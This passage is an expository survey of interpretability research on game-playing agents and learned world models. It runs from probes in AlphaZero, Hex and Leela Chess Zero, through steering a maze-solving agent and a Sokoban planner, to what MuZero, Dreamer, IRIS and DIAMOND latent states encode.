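McGrath and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. Like an SAE, it expresses activations as sums of learned directions, but they used only 36 directions per block, far fewer than an SAE would have. One direction in the third block represented the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square. Most directions in later blocks remained unexplained.

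### Probes and behaviour in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared probe results with the behaviour of an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board. In Hex, two players take turns to fill cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The nine concepts studied were patterns of pieces. In a bridge, for example, two pieces can connect through either of two empty cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player fills the other.

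They generated 2,500 boards for each concept and trained linear probes at every layer to detect it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the rearranged boards from its accuracy on the real ones.

The behavioural tests use 100 boards per concept. On most of these boards, the agent wins only if it answers the opponent's moves as the concept requires. Two concepts concern cells not worth filling, such as dead cells, which cannot affect the result. For these two, the agent passes the test if it leaves such cells empty.

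By the end of training, the probes and the behavioral tests mostly agreed. The patterns that help a player connect were decodable, and the agent used them to win. Dead cells were harder to decode, and the agent still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. Since such moves often don't affect who wins, training may do little to teach the network the concept.

For most concepts, the agent's behaviour improved before probe accuracy did, and the agent passed the tests with search before its policy output passed them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the agent first finds concepts through search and the network then learns them. If so, a probe on the network can miss an ability the agent already has when it uses search. But the tests use forced sequences, so the agent may have calculated the winning reply through search without using a concept. Lovering and colleagues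 did not edit the activations, so their evidence linking the probe results to the agent's play is correlational.

The Hex result also shows that such probes don't depend on convolutions. The first layer of this network receives the board as a list of cells, without any information about which ones touch. The network learned which cells touch during training, at about the same time as the other concepts.

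### Finding new concepts in search trees

The probes in both studies could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar ones in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They found candidate vectors as follows:

1. Select positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo rating points apart, prefer different moves. At that difference, the stronger version should score about 68% against the weaker one.
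2. Run the search from each position. Keep the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several inferior lines that branch off at different depths.
3. Record the activations z⁺ along the preferred line and z⁻ along an inferior one.
4. Find the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. For a plan that prevents something, reverse the inequality.

In a small example, the preferred line gives the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and the inferior line gives (1, 2) and (2, 2). The differences are (2, −1) and (2, 0). The zero vector would satisfy the inequality as written, so we require a margin of 1. The solution is then v = (0.5, 0), with zero weight on the second number in each activation because it isn't needed. This vector scores the preferred line 1.5 and 2 and the inferior line 0.5 and 1.

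Many vectors found in this way fit only one position or represent familiar ideas, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first, teachability, tested whether an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero could learn the concept a vector represents. They selected positions that exemplified the concept and a checkpoint that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to match the final version's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions learned to solve new examples faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

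The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and extracted the main directions of each set of activations. They kept a vector only if, for any number of directions, AlphaZero's reconstructed it better than the same number of human ones. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. The filter compares only positions that occur in games, so a vector that passes may still represent an idea that grandmasters know but that rarely appears on the board.

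Schut and colleagues also tested whether such vectors affect play, using known strategic themes with 100 puzzles each. They replaced an activation z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where β was usually 0.01. This increased the share of puzzles that the policy output solved, and more so for vectors that had identified their theme more accurately. That is evidence of use, which the earlier probes lacked. But the comparison was with the unedited network, not with random vectors, and the formula mostly shrinks the original activation. With α = 0.5, the activation is halved and the added vector is only 1% as long as what remains.

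### The grandmaster study

The four participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores without names, as percentages. With 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, they correspond to these numbers:

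| Player | Before | After | Reported change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. All four improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues did not swap the sets for half the players to rule this out. The players may also have learned something general, for instance that the answer was often a quiet or surprising move. To test for this, another group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did.

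The players' comments are some evidence that they learned specific plans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to move its bishop to g5, provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then retreat the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3, but recognised the point of the detour after seeing AlphaZero's line. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in the first phase and two of four in the last.

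### Leela Chess Zero and the move to transformers

Newer research on chess networks mostly studies Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Its current networks are transformers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Results from Leela therefore show that the tools work outside language models, but not that they work without attention. Researchers have studied Go networks less. In 2023, Haoxing Du applied the logit lens to Leela Zero, a Go program with a residual convolutional network, but only to measure how much predictions diverged.

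Leela's transformer is also useful because it is post-norm, and Paulo and colleagues had questioned whether the reasoning behind the logit lens applies to such networks. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the lens by removing the later layers' contributions but keeping their normalisation steps. This gives a playable policy at every depth. The policy's Elo rating was 609 after the first layer, 1,082 after the eleventh, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network.

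The lens also revealed puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. Of these, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. They computed a direction that increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, scaled it to half the length of a typical activation, and subtracted it after the second-to-last layer. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, and random vectors did much worse. On a separate set of puzzles that a middle layer had solved but the final output got wrong, the edit recovered 71.7%. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than recover answers that the last layers suppressed.

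In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied sparse dictionaries to another Leela network, BT4. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward step's output from its input, and a similar method for attention. They could check features against the rules of chess. A feature for the opponent's knights was active on exactly the right squares. Another, for squares where the opponent's queen threatened mate, was right 67% of the time when active, but was active on only 10% of such squares.

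In one position, White could give mate in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%. Removing White's g2 pawn from the board raised the probability to 92%. Leaving the pawn in place but deleting the feature that detected it raised the probability to 91%. Editing the activation therefore had almost the same effect as editing the input, though Lin and colleagues chose this position as a case study. Some features remained difficult to interpret, and language models did not reliably explain features even when given the board.

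## Steering game-playing agents: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

McGrath and colleagues chose not to edit AlphaZero's activations, partly because it is hard to change one chess concept without changing another. Edits are easier to check in simpler games, where a researcher can watch whether the agent moves to the place or in the direction that the edit is meant to represent. Researchers have tried such edits on two convolutional agents, one that solves mazes and one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), without language or human examples.

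### A maze solver with an ambiguous goal

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze solver for a study of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. This differs from a failure of skill, such as getting lost.

The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a random maze and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner. An agent that looked for cheese and one that headed for that corner would have earned similar rewards, so the network could have learned either goal.

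*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network turns a small colour image of the maze into probabilities for four moves and for staying still. It has residual connections within three groups of layers, but a convolution and a pooling step separate the groups, so a vector added in one group does not pass unchanged to the output.

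When the cheese was not in the corner, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues tested it in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps between the cheese and the decision square. The straight-line distance to the decision square helped predict the outcome even when they accounted for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. Apparently, the agent is more likely to go to cheese that looks close.

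Langosco and colleagues had also trained versions with larger and smaller cheese areas. The two networks trained with cheese only in the corner square or the 2-by-2 area around it did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer computes 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network uses them, they ran a resampling test:

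1. Run the network on one maze and record the 11 channels.
2. Run it on a second maze, but replace its 11 channels with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the most probable move at the decision square changes.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the replacement should matter only when the two mazes have cheese in different places. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but the changes that occurred with the cheese in the same place suggest that they carry other information too.

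The contrast was smaller when Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26% for cheese in a random place and 0.88% for cheese in the same place. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels gave 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The contrast may be smaller because the cheese's position doesn't affect the best move in most parts of a maze.

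### Where edits could send the agent

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to 5.5 at the grid position matching a chosen square. Changing just this one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the agent head for the chosen square and ignore the real cheese.

They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to it. For example, a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

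These scores are not success rates. An agent with a score of 0.647 would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), but its success rate is higher because it can still arrive after a wasted move or a detour.

The agent was harder to steer to squares farther from the path between its starting point and the top-right corner, and harder to steer in larger mazes. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the 11 channels do not capture.

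Mini and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the whole layer. The "cheese vector" is the activation for a maze with cheese minus the activation for the same maze without it, both with the agent at the start. The "top-right vector" compares a maze with an altered version in which a path leads further into the corner. They tested both at the decision squares of 100 mazes:

| Edit | Effect |
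|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Agent much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect |
| Add the top-right vector | Agent more likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Agent no less likely to go to the corner |

Subtracting the cheese vector at the starting square is guaranteed to work, because it produces exactly the activation for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting it also worked after the agent had moved, which was not guaranteed. It worked in other mazes too, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. The vector therefore represents cheese at a particular place rather than a general desire for cheese, which may be why adding it a second time had no effect.

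The two failed edits would have corrected the misgeneralisation by making the agent pursue the cheese more or the corner less. Mini and colleagues could therefore use these vectors to strengthen the unintended behaviour but not to reduce it.

### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area surrounded by walls.

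The network, a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues. It is an LSTM whose gates are convolutions, so each layer has a cell state and a hidden state of 32 numbers each for every square of the board. At each update, a square receives information from its neighbours and a summary of the whole board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick. After the third tick, a small nonlinear network chooses a move and estimates the future reward.

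The DRC has no residual stream. Unlike AlphaZero, it is also model-free, meaning it has no search program or simulator of the game. Extra computation before its first move still improves its play. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a DRC made to wait six steps at the start of each level solved 4.7 percentage points more medium-difficulty levels.

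### Two concepts for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an internal plan that could explain this. They trained probes for two concepts at each square of the board:

- agent direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- box direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"

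The labels came from what the agent did later in the level. Each probe received only the 32 cell values of one layer at one square, so it needed only 160 weights for the five possible answers. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. They scored probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and gives each of the five answers equal weight. Equal weighting matters because the correct answer for most squares is "never".

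The probes on the network did far better than the baseline for both concepts at all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped these probes, although it improved the baseline considerably. The network thus stores its plan for a square at that square, so the plan can be edited one square at a time.

### How plans form and change

The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these routes from tick to tick. In one level, the network first planned to push a box through a short corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, it replaced this plan with a longer route. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one of them to another.

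When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network changed its plan to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the old plan. It also formed plans when they removed the agent from the board.

They chose these examples by hand, but two measurements support them. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate during five forced waiting steps. In another test, the obvious first push blocked a corridor with a box at its far end. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time, but with 14 squares it needed three waiting steps to do the same. One would expect this if the plan has to grow back from the far end before the agent can notice the problem.

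The agent sometimes gives itself this extra time by walking in a circle. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these circles usually began in the first five steps, when the plan was still poor. The F1 of the box-direction probe rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable times in other levels. Forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles.

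### Steering the plan

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the cell state at squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

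In one set of 200 levels, the routes were paths for the agent. In another 200, they were routes for a box. As a control, Bush and colleagues used random vectors of similar length. The table gives averages over five trained and five random probes:

| Layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
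| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent routes have higher success rates, but the box routes at layer 3 provide better evidence. In the box levels, vectors from random probes at layer 3 almost never worked. In the agent levels, the success rates of the five random probes at that layer had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one probe must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Leaving out the edits along the short route also reduced success much more in the agent levels than in the box levels. Much of the effect in the agent levels may therefore come from disrupting the short route, which a random vector can sometimes do too.

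Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the agent always blocked a corridor with its first push and so never solved the level. When Bush and colleagues edited its plan to move the box aside or send the agent into the corridor, it could solve levels that it otherwise solved only with extra waiting steps.

### The minimal edit

Bush and colleagues added a vector of fixed length, whatever the activation was beforehand. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

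h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction. Suppose that p = (2, 1), α = 30 and the activation is h = (3, 4):

1. The current score is p·h = 6 + 4 = 10, which is 20 too low.
2. The squared length of p is 4 + 1 = 5, so the edit adds 20/5 = 4 times p.
3. The new activation is (3, 4) + (8, 4) = (11, 8), and its score is 22 + 8 = 30.

An activation of (14, 3) already has a score of 31, so the formula does not change it. The formula makes the shortest edit that reaches the target, because any movement perpendicular to p adds length without changing the score. Adding p once, as Bush and colleagues did, would raise the score by 5 in both cases. For the direction probes, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the competing answers to zero.

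They tested four probes on levels from a standard hard set. The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent did what the edit specified. For the best case, they tried every alternative direction or choice and counted a success if any of them worked:

| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
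| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for agent direction but controls behaviour slightly less, one of many cases in which a probe's accuracy does not predict how well it steers. For box direction, the average result fell short of the best case because the agent often refused pushes that would have trapped a box against a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only the square where the box stood, so the plan at other squares still contradicted the edit. When they stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

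Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could steer the agent's own path more reliably than a box's. But they repeatedly edited several squares, in levels where either path led to the same boxes. In ordinary hard levels, where the agent has to go depends largely on the boxes. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths to a box, editing the agent-direction concept did determine which one the agent took. The concept probably affects behaviour mainly when the plan for the boxes allows more than one path.

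The plan does not depend on recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual convolutional network on Sokoban that has no memory and recomputes its whole plan before each move. A box-direction probe on this network reached an F1 of 84.5.

### Does the network search?

Both groups agree that the DRC represents a plan, improves it over time and acts on it. Bush and colleagues go further and describe the process as a bidirectional search that extends several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they meet. They regard the abandoned corridor and the reassigned boxes as signs that the network evaluates its plans.

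Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used a stricter definition of search, which requires a network to generate several plans, estimate the outcome of each and select the one with the highest value. They found no sign of the last two steps. A linear probe on the whole board could predict the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.977), but it could do so just by counting the squares on the planned path. Probes at individual squares revealed no separate values for competing plans. The waiting time that a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

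They reasonably had low confidence in this negative conclusion, because the network could search with different heuristics from A*'s, and a linear probe can miss a comparison that the network represents in another way.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and classified 59 as path channels. Most of these have a simple meaning. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. Some channels represent moves in the next ten steps or so and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

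Erasing what the path channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights between path channels show how a plan develops:

1. Boxes and targets in the image activate path channels on and around their squares.
2. Convolution weights copy this activation to the next square along the route, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning.
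3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights spread these back along the route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest remains.

Editing the network confirmed the last two steps. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few ticks. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at obstacles positive, the plan next to them persisted in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Four other training runs also produced path channels, extension weights and, in most cases, the same pattern of suppression. The researchers can't yet explain what determines when the network switches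 from one box to another.

This account supports the bidirectional process that Bush and colleagues had inferred from the arrows. It also adds competition between simultaneous plans, which the 2024 study had not found. But the network compares the strength of activations at a square, not the expected rewards of complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by setting up an internal state with two unfinished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because its straight final stretch produced a stronger activation. When the longer route was three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

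The network normally chooses shorter routes because they are complete sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activations as a kind of learned value function, but acknowledge that the activations don't reflect the 0.1 penalty per step used in training. The network meets even the 2024 definition of search if activation strength counts as value, but not if value has to be a prediction of reward.

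The experiment also resembles a mild version of the maze solver's problem. During training, the route that is complete first is usually also the shortest, so the rewards hardly distinguish a preference for the first complete route from a preference for the shortest one. In this experiment, separating the two required an artificial internal state, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference harmless.

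### Single channels compared with probes and SAEs

Since the path channels have such clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could edit them directly, without a probe. The table compares the best-case results:

| Concept edited | Through a probe | Through channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Agent direction | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Next move | Not tested | 98.9% to 99.7% |

They argue that the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which helps prediction but weakens an edit. The results for agent direction fit this explanation well. The difference for box direction is within the margin of error, and the probe results come from harder levels. The near-perfect control over the next move is unsurprising, because the channels that control it sit just before the output.

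SAEs did not improve on single channels either. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 hidden-state values at each square, with dictionaries 16 to 64 times as large. A single channel already represented every feature they could interpret. For "the agent will move right next", the best SAE feature had an F1 of 85.8, compared with 91.7 for the channel and 92.2 for a linear probe. SAEs are most useful when concepts are spread over many units, which was not the case here. Radford and colleagues' guess that gates lead an LSTM to represent concepts in single units would explain this, but the maze solver has no gates and also has channels with a clear meaning.

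The DRC's plan persists mainly because the convolutions rewrite it at every tick, so its memory does not work like a residual stream. An LSTM can keep an added vector in its cell, but when Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by only 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the network solved no levels.

This rewriting fails on large boards. The final part of the network accepts only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the hidden state. The network could then play larger levels, but on a 40-by-40 board its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, much like a push with λ below 1. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 raised the size of the largest zigzag levels it could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. When the factor was 1.4, a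 plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

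## Learned world models: MuZero, Dreamer and their successors

The Sokoban player plans without a separate model of the game, but other agents learn a world model and use it to predict, step by step, where their actions would lead. Each predicted state is a set of activations, so a probe could in principle decode the agent's predictions from them. How well this works depends partly on what information training requires the activations to contain.

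### Two training aims

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, plans with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. It consists of three functions:

- representation: s = encode(o) turns recent observations into a latent state, the list of numbers that stands for the current situation
- dynamics: (r, s′) = step(s, a) predicts the reward for an action and the next latent state
- prediction: (p, v) = predict(s) gives move probabilities and a value, the expected future reward

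Before each move, MuZero encodes its observations and applies its dynamics function repeatedly to search through possible continuations. Training runs the model through several steps of a recorded game, using the actions that were played, and reduces the errors in its predicted reward, value and policy. The loss does not require the latent state to describe the next image or board. A model that predicts the right values is called value-equivalent, even if it gets little else right.

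Dreamer's latent state has a deterministic part h and a random part z. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, give the equations for DreamerV3, where ~ means a random draw:

- memory: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)), computed by a GRU
- with an image o_t: z_t ~ q(z | h_t, o_t)
- when imagining: z_t ~ p(z | h_t)
- training loss: image error + reward error + continuation error + β KL(q ‖ p)

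The image error measures how well a decoder can reconstruct the current image from h_t and z_t, and the continuation error measures how well the model predicts whether the episode continues. The KL term penalizes differences between the distribution Dreamer uses for imagining and the one it computes from a real image. This directly trains Dreamer's imagined and encoded states to be similar, which MuZero's loss does not do.

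A toy environment illustrates what MuZero may discard. An agent walks along a corridor of four squares and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the fourth. A lamp on the wall is red or blue at random and has no effect. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first three squares have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the best move is always to the right, whatever the lamp's colour. MuZero can treat the red and blue versions of a square as identical, so a probe for the lamp's colour might do no better than guessing. Dreamer has to reconstruct the lamp in its observations, so its latent state needs to encode the colour. If a red lamp meant that the fourth square gave no reward, MuZero would need to encode the colour too.

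MuZero's training allows this loss of information but does not require it. Some Dreamer variants no longer reconstruct images. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), NE-Dreamer instead predicts the encoding of the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches its latent state to the encoding of the current image.

### What MuZero's latent states contain

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained MuZero on simple control tasks. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe its situation completely. They gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers and plotted its three main directions.

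Although MuZero had learned only from rewards, the encoded states formed a curved sheet that preserved most of the grid of positions and velocities, with some parts stretched and others compressed. Situations with similar values lay close together, while those with nearly the same position and velocity could lie far apart if their values differed. This is a weak test of what MuZero discards, since position and velocity both help predict how soon the car will reach the top. A linear probe can misread a quantity that varies along a curved sheet like this one.

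De Vries and colleagues then compared two latent paths for the same successful drive. They produced the first by encoding every real observation, and the second, imagined path by encoding only the first observation and computing the later states with the dynamics function. The two paths should have coincided, but the imagined one repeatedly ran through a different region of the latent space across experiments. They proposed two extra training terms to bring the paths together. One penalises the squared distance between imagined and encoded states, and the other requires a decoder to recover the observation from the imagined state.

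A model with a value-equivalent training aim may also predict values badly. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this with 80 agents trained on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander or the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with those the real environment gave. The model became less accurate as the policy under test moved away from the one that had collected the training data, which limits how much planning can improve on the existing policy. This limit matters less in practice because MuZero's search favours moves that the policy output rates as probable, and the model is more accurate for those. For a plan the agent would rarely choose, even a probe that reads the imagined state perfectly may therefore describe a future that would not occur.

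In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder to make its imagined states visible. They used two board games (9-by-9 Go and Gomoku) and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong). In the board games, the decoded positions were accurate after a few imagined moves but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared sooner, and the ball in Breakout was missing even when the decoder received the encoding of a real frame. Training covered only five imagined steps, and in the Atari games the model's predictions deteriorated markedly beyond that.

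MuZero still played well because planning compensated for many of these errors, although very large search trees reduced its performance. It also encodes a real observation before every move, so errors from one search do not carry over into the next.

The decoder results may not hold exactly for an ordinary MuZero, because the decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network and so encouraged the latent states to keep visual details that MuZero might otherwise drop. For the Atari games, Guei and colleagues also added a term that aligned imagined states with encoded ones. The missing ball is more telling because the network was trained to make it recoverable and still failed to do so. Adding the decoder changed playing strength only moderately. For example, the average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman.

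### From encoded to imagined states

Researchers usually train probes on encoded states, because the true labels for those states are known. If imagined states lie in a different region of the latent space, a probe can fail on them even when they contain the right information.

Suppose a world model encodes a car's position x as (x, 1 − x). Three linear probes can then read the position perfectly. The first returns the first number, the second returns 1 minus the second number, and the third averages the two results. At x = 0.6 the encoded state is (0.6, 0.4), and all three give 0.6. If the imagined state for the same position is (0.6, 0.1), they give 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, so only the first is still correct. Tests on encoded states could not have shown which probe would stay accurate on imagined ones, because all three agree on every encoded state.

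Zhang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on both kinds of state. In their environment, an action could change an object's colour, or its size and shape, while its position and the background image changed at random at every step. They trained small nonlinear networks as probes on Dreamer's state, then ran Dreamer forward for 15 imagined steps and compared the probes' outputs with the attributes the actions should have produced.

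The shape probe lost most of its accuracy over the 15 steps. The encoded state still held the object's position almost perfectly, even though the position was random and therefore useless for predicting anything. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the image reconstruction error, which is summed over pixels and so rewards keeping whatever helps reproduce the image. The background covered about 80 to 98% of each image. Reconstruction thus keeps information that a value-based objective could discard, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps what it needs for long predictions.

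They collected one set of episodes to train the probes and another to test imagined states, which suggests that they trained the probes only on encoded states. If so, part of the drop could come from a mismatch like the one in the example rather than from lost information. Such a mismatch is not inevitable, since probes remained almost perfect after 15 imagined steps in a modified Dreamer that redraws mainly the parts of the image that matter for its dynamics.

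In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured the drift without probes. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the R², as a percentage, between the states a model predicts for a sequence of actions and the states it encodes when those actions are taken in the real environment. They compared DreamerV3 with two models that do not reconstruct images: TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values much as MuZero does, and LeWorldModel, which learns to predict its own encodings without rewards.

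These are the scores after ten imagined steps on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright:

| Model | Trained on the true state | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
| LeWorldModel | 100% | 97% |

Ten steps are only a fraction of a second of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also applied probes trained on encoded states to the imagined ones. Across models, the probes' accuracy correlated strongly with latent rollout consistency (0.81). The researchers warn, however, that the probes' own errors may contribute at longer horizons. Anyone who wants to read an agent's imagined future could use the consistency score as a first check, since it requires no concept labels.

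### IRIS and DIAMOND

Other world models predict images directly. IRIS turns each game frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND uses a diffusion model, which produces the next frame by gradually removing noise. Its network is a convolutional U-Net, which shrinks the image to a bottleneck and enlarges it again, with skip connections that copy early activations to later layers.

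Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear and nonlinear probes on 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong, with labels from the Atari console's memory. The R² scores for the best layer were as follows:

| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Breakout: ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
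| Breakout: paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong: ball | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

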